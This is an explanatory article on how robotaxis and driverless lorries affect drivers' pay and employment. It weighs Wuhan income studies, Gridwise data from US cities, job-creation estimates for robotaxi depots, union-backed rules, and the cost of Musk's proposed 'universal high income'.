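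Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of people who drive for a living. Uber (2025) reported 9.4 million drivers and couriers, and Reuters' *China’s drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers* put the number of ride-hailing drivers in China at 7 million in 2024. Many work part-time or for more than one app.

### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

Yu et al. studied the arrival of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, using more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' income. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in income among drivers exposed to robotaxis with the change among drivers who were not. For example, if income fell by 15% in the first group and 4% in the second, the estimated effect of robotaxis would be a drop of 11 percentage points. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hurt both groups equally, such as a weak economy.

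Researchers estimated a short-run fall of 10.9% in drivers' average daily income. Drivers they surveyed also linked robotaxis to longer hours, more stress and a wish to find other work.

The effect is surprisingly large. The South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future* described the robotaxi fleet in 2024 as tiny compared with the city's 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars. To take 10.9% of the business of 18,000 taxis, robotaxis would have to do the work of almost 2,000 of them. The fleet may have grown during the study, or the drivers in the sample may have worked mainly in the districts where robotaxis ran. Something other than robotaxis may also have affected those drivers more than the comparison group.

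One possible cause is competition from other human drivers. KrASIA's *Does autonomous driving solve the ride-hailing industry's woes, or make them worse?* reports that the number of Chinese ride-hailing certificates rose from 2.08 million in May 2020 to 6.57 million in December 2023, while monthly orders stayed at around 800 million from 2021 to 2023. This would have put pressure on drivers' incomes even without robotaxis. If the new drivers were concentrated in the same districts as Apollo Go, the method would overstate the robotaxis' effect.

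### Pay in American cities with robotaxis

Most of the American evidence comes from Gridwise, which collects pay and trip records from ride-hailing drivers and compares robotaxi cities with the whole country. *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, a post on the drivers' blog The Rideshare Guy, gives Gridwise's hourly pay figures for July 2024 to July 2025. Gridwise's own *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* covers the platform fee rate, the share of the fare that Uber or Lyft keeps, from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026.

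| City | Hourly pay, 2024 to 2025 | Platform fee rate, 2024 to 2026 | Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | -6.9% | -46.3% | 82.4 million (whole Bay Area) |
| Austin | -5.3% | -18.4% | 21.1 million |
| Los Angeles | -4.7% | -3.3% | 67.1 million |
| Phoenix | -3.8% | -12.9% | 92.1 million |
| Atlanta | No figure | -28.7% | 8.6 million |
| National comparison | +1.0% | +6.9% | |

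The early figures are consistent with robotaxis taking rides from human drivers. Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported in January that trips per hour had fallen nearly twice as fast in the robotaxi cities as nationwide, and drivers earn less per hour when they wait longer between passengers.

By mid-2026 the median fare in San Francisco was still $16.95, but the platform's fee had dropped from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five cities, bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while other incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18. Uber and Lyft may be paying more to keep drivers in the cities where they compete with Waymo, though Gridwise says its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market.

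A rise in quarterly earnings doesn't mean that the hourly rate recovered. A driver who earns 5% less per hour but works 22% more hours takes home 16% more. The average can also rise because the worst-paid drivers have left. In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) found that when Uber and its rivals arrived, low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to quit, while high earners mostly stayed.

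In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay, according to Landymore (2026) in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*.

Of the five cities, Phoenix has the most Waymo miles but the smallest fall in hourly pay, and Atlanta has the fewest miles but the second-largest cut in platform fees. If robotaxis were the main cause, the biggest changes should be in the cities where they drive most. Five cities are too few for a firm conclusion, but this mismatch is a reason to look for other causes.

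At least two things could plausibly explain the falls in hourly pay that Gridwise measured. One is growth in the number of drivers, because each driver waits longer when more of them share the same rides. The number of self-employed people in the taxi trade grew by nearly 122,000, or about a tenth, between 2022 and 2023, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025). The other is changes to the platforms' pay rules. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) found that an earnings guarantee at Lyft, together with the extra business that followed, raised the hourly earnings of the drivers who got it by between 18.1% and 80.6%. The low end of that range is more than twice the largest fall in hourly pay that Gridwise measured.

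Robotaxis are still too rare to have much effect on drivers' pay nationally. The Rideshare Guy reported that the investment firm Jefferies estimated a million Waymo rides a week would be 1.2% of American ride-hailing. Waymo provides about half that many. A stronger test of the effect on pay would compare the earnings of drivers just inside Waymo's operating area with those of drivers just outside it, before and after the service expands.

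Even a perfect study of these cities would be little help in predicting drivers' pay if AI drove 90% of distance. A San Francisco driver who loses rides today can work in a suburb that Waymo doesn't serve, or deliver food, but both options would shrink if driverless vehicles spread everywhere. But modelling described by the UCLA Anderson Review suggests that drivers could gain from sharing an app with robotaxis, depending on how the app assigns rides.

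Fortune (2017) reported on an Oxford study which found that after Uber arrived, employment rose for both waged and self-employed taxi drivers, while the waged drivers' earnings fell by as much as 10%. The rise in employment is only partly encouraging as a precedent, because Uber needed a driver for every car, whereas a robotaxi company could make rides cheaper and more popular without hiring drivers for them.

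### Driverless lorries

The self-driving lorry company Aurora began regular driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston, the best-known driverless lorry route, in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the lorry's maker, Paccar.

Any effect of driverless lorries on hiring is too small to see. FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs* (2025) reported 2,700 more jobs in the American haulage industry in June 2025 than a year earlier, a rise of 0.17%. If a long-distance driver covers 100,000 miles a year, a hundred driverless lorries covering 150,000 miles each would do the work of 150 people. That is less than 0.01% of heavy-lorry drivers, and ordinary changes in freight demand would have a much larger effect on jobs.

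Companies have a strong reason to automate long routes first. Federal rules limit a lorry driver to 11 hours of driving before taking 10 hours off. A 1,000-mile run at 55 mph takes about 18 hours, so a lone driver needs at least 28 hours with the required break, while a driverless lorry would need little more than 18.

### The work that robotaxis create

Robotaxi companies still need people to clean, charge and repair the cars. *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* gives tyre changes and sensor calibration as examples. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, describes research concluding that robotaxis redistribute work across other roles. Landymore's *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (2026) reports that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymos. A depot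 worker told Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, that the cleaning can be unpleasant. Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo has paid gig workers up to $24 to close a door that a passenger left open.

No company publishes the number of jobs per car, but it can be roughly estimated. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February. Filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so 70 posts require about 290 jobs, or about one for every ten cars. If cleaning, charging and repairs took an hour of labour per car per day, they would add just under two jobs per ten cars, for a total of about 0.27 jobs per car.

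Each Waymo car gives about 130 rides a week, while a full-time driver who completes two trips an hour gives 80. One car so does the work of about 1.6 drivers, and it creates roughly one job for every six it could replace. This estimate leaves out engineers and the people who build the cars. It also overstates the job losses by assuming that every robotaxi ride would otherwise have gone to a human driver, when some passengers would have walked, driven themselves or stayed at home.

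### Unions and rules that require a person

Drivers' organisations have influenced the law more than robotaxis have affected drivers' jobs. The Teamsters, the main American lorry drivers' union, backed two California bills that would have required a trained person aboard driverless lorries of more than 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed both, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in 2023 and the other in 2024. Worries about jobs also helped stall the robotaxi bill in Washington, DC, in November 2026.

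In Wuhan, the fear of robotaxis was about income. Liu Yi, a construction worker who started driving part-time when building slowed, told Reuters in 2024 that "everyone will go hungry". Some of the anger at robotaxis has little to do with work. Quartz noted that the protesters who burned Waymos in Los Angeles in 2025 were demonstrating against immigration raids.

The important question for Musk's forecast is whether drivers can delay permission for driverless vehicles in large states. A rule that every lorry must carry a person responsible for driving would exclude all lorry miles from the narrow count. The miles would still count if the person were aboard only to handle the load.

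### How many jobs 90% would expose

Suppose that software drove 90% of the distance in each of the four groups of jobs, and that this exposed 90% of the jobs in each group to automation. The share of working time spent driving is an assumption in every row.

| Vehicle | Exposed jobs | Time at the wheel | Driving work, in full jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy lorries | 2.01 million | 70% | 1.41 million |
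| Delivery vans and light lorries | 1.38 million | 40% | 0.55 million |
| Buses | 0.49 million | 60% | 0.29 million |
| Taxis, ride-hailing cars, shuttles and limousines | 0.41 million | 80% | 0.33 million |
| Total | 4.29 million | | 2.58 million |

About 4.3 million jobs would be exposed, meaning that software could do a large part of the work. The driving itself adds up to about 2.6 million full jobs, and people would still have to do the other work in those jobs. Neither total includes the more than one million people who earn some money from ride-hailing.

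The first figure is probably too high, because the number of driving jobs doesn't fall in proportion to the distance people drive. A haulage firm with six long-distance drivers who each cover 100,000 miles a year, and four local drivers who each cover 16,000, could automate 90% of its distance and still need the four local drivers.

Driving jobs could also decline without layoffs. Based on the Bureau's figures, about 520,000 people leave these occupations each year, or 11% of the total. If that share kept leaving and employers hired no replacements, only about a third of today's workers would remain after nine years. The harm would then fall largely on people who would otherwise have become drivers. Cheaper freight could also increase demand for loading and delivery work.

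The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 12% more taxi and ride-hailing drivers in 2035 than in 2025. This is weak evidence against Musk's prediction, because the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster.

### Musk's "universal high income"

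Musk has said since at least 2024 that AI and robots will make work optional and give everyone a "universal high income". Replacing the median pay of all 4.3 million exposed jobs would cost about $214 billion a year. If AI drove 90% of the distance now driven in the United States, a charge of about 7 cents on each driverless mile would raise that much. This would add about a fifth to the 30 to 40 cents a mile that Musk has forecast for a Cybercab ride, a large increase but plausibly an affordable one.

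The savings from removing a driver go first to the company that owns the vehicle, and competition may lead it to pass some of them on to passengers as lower fares. A lorry driver who loses a job paying $57,440 a year gets a share only through a tax, a benefit or a new job. The depot and remote-assistance work in the Waymo estimate would employ only about one driver in six.
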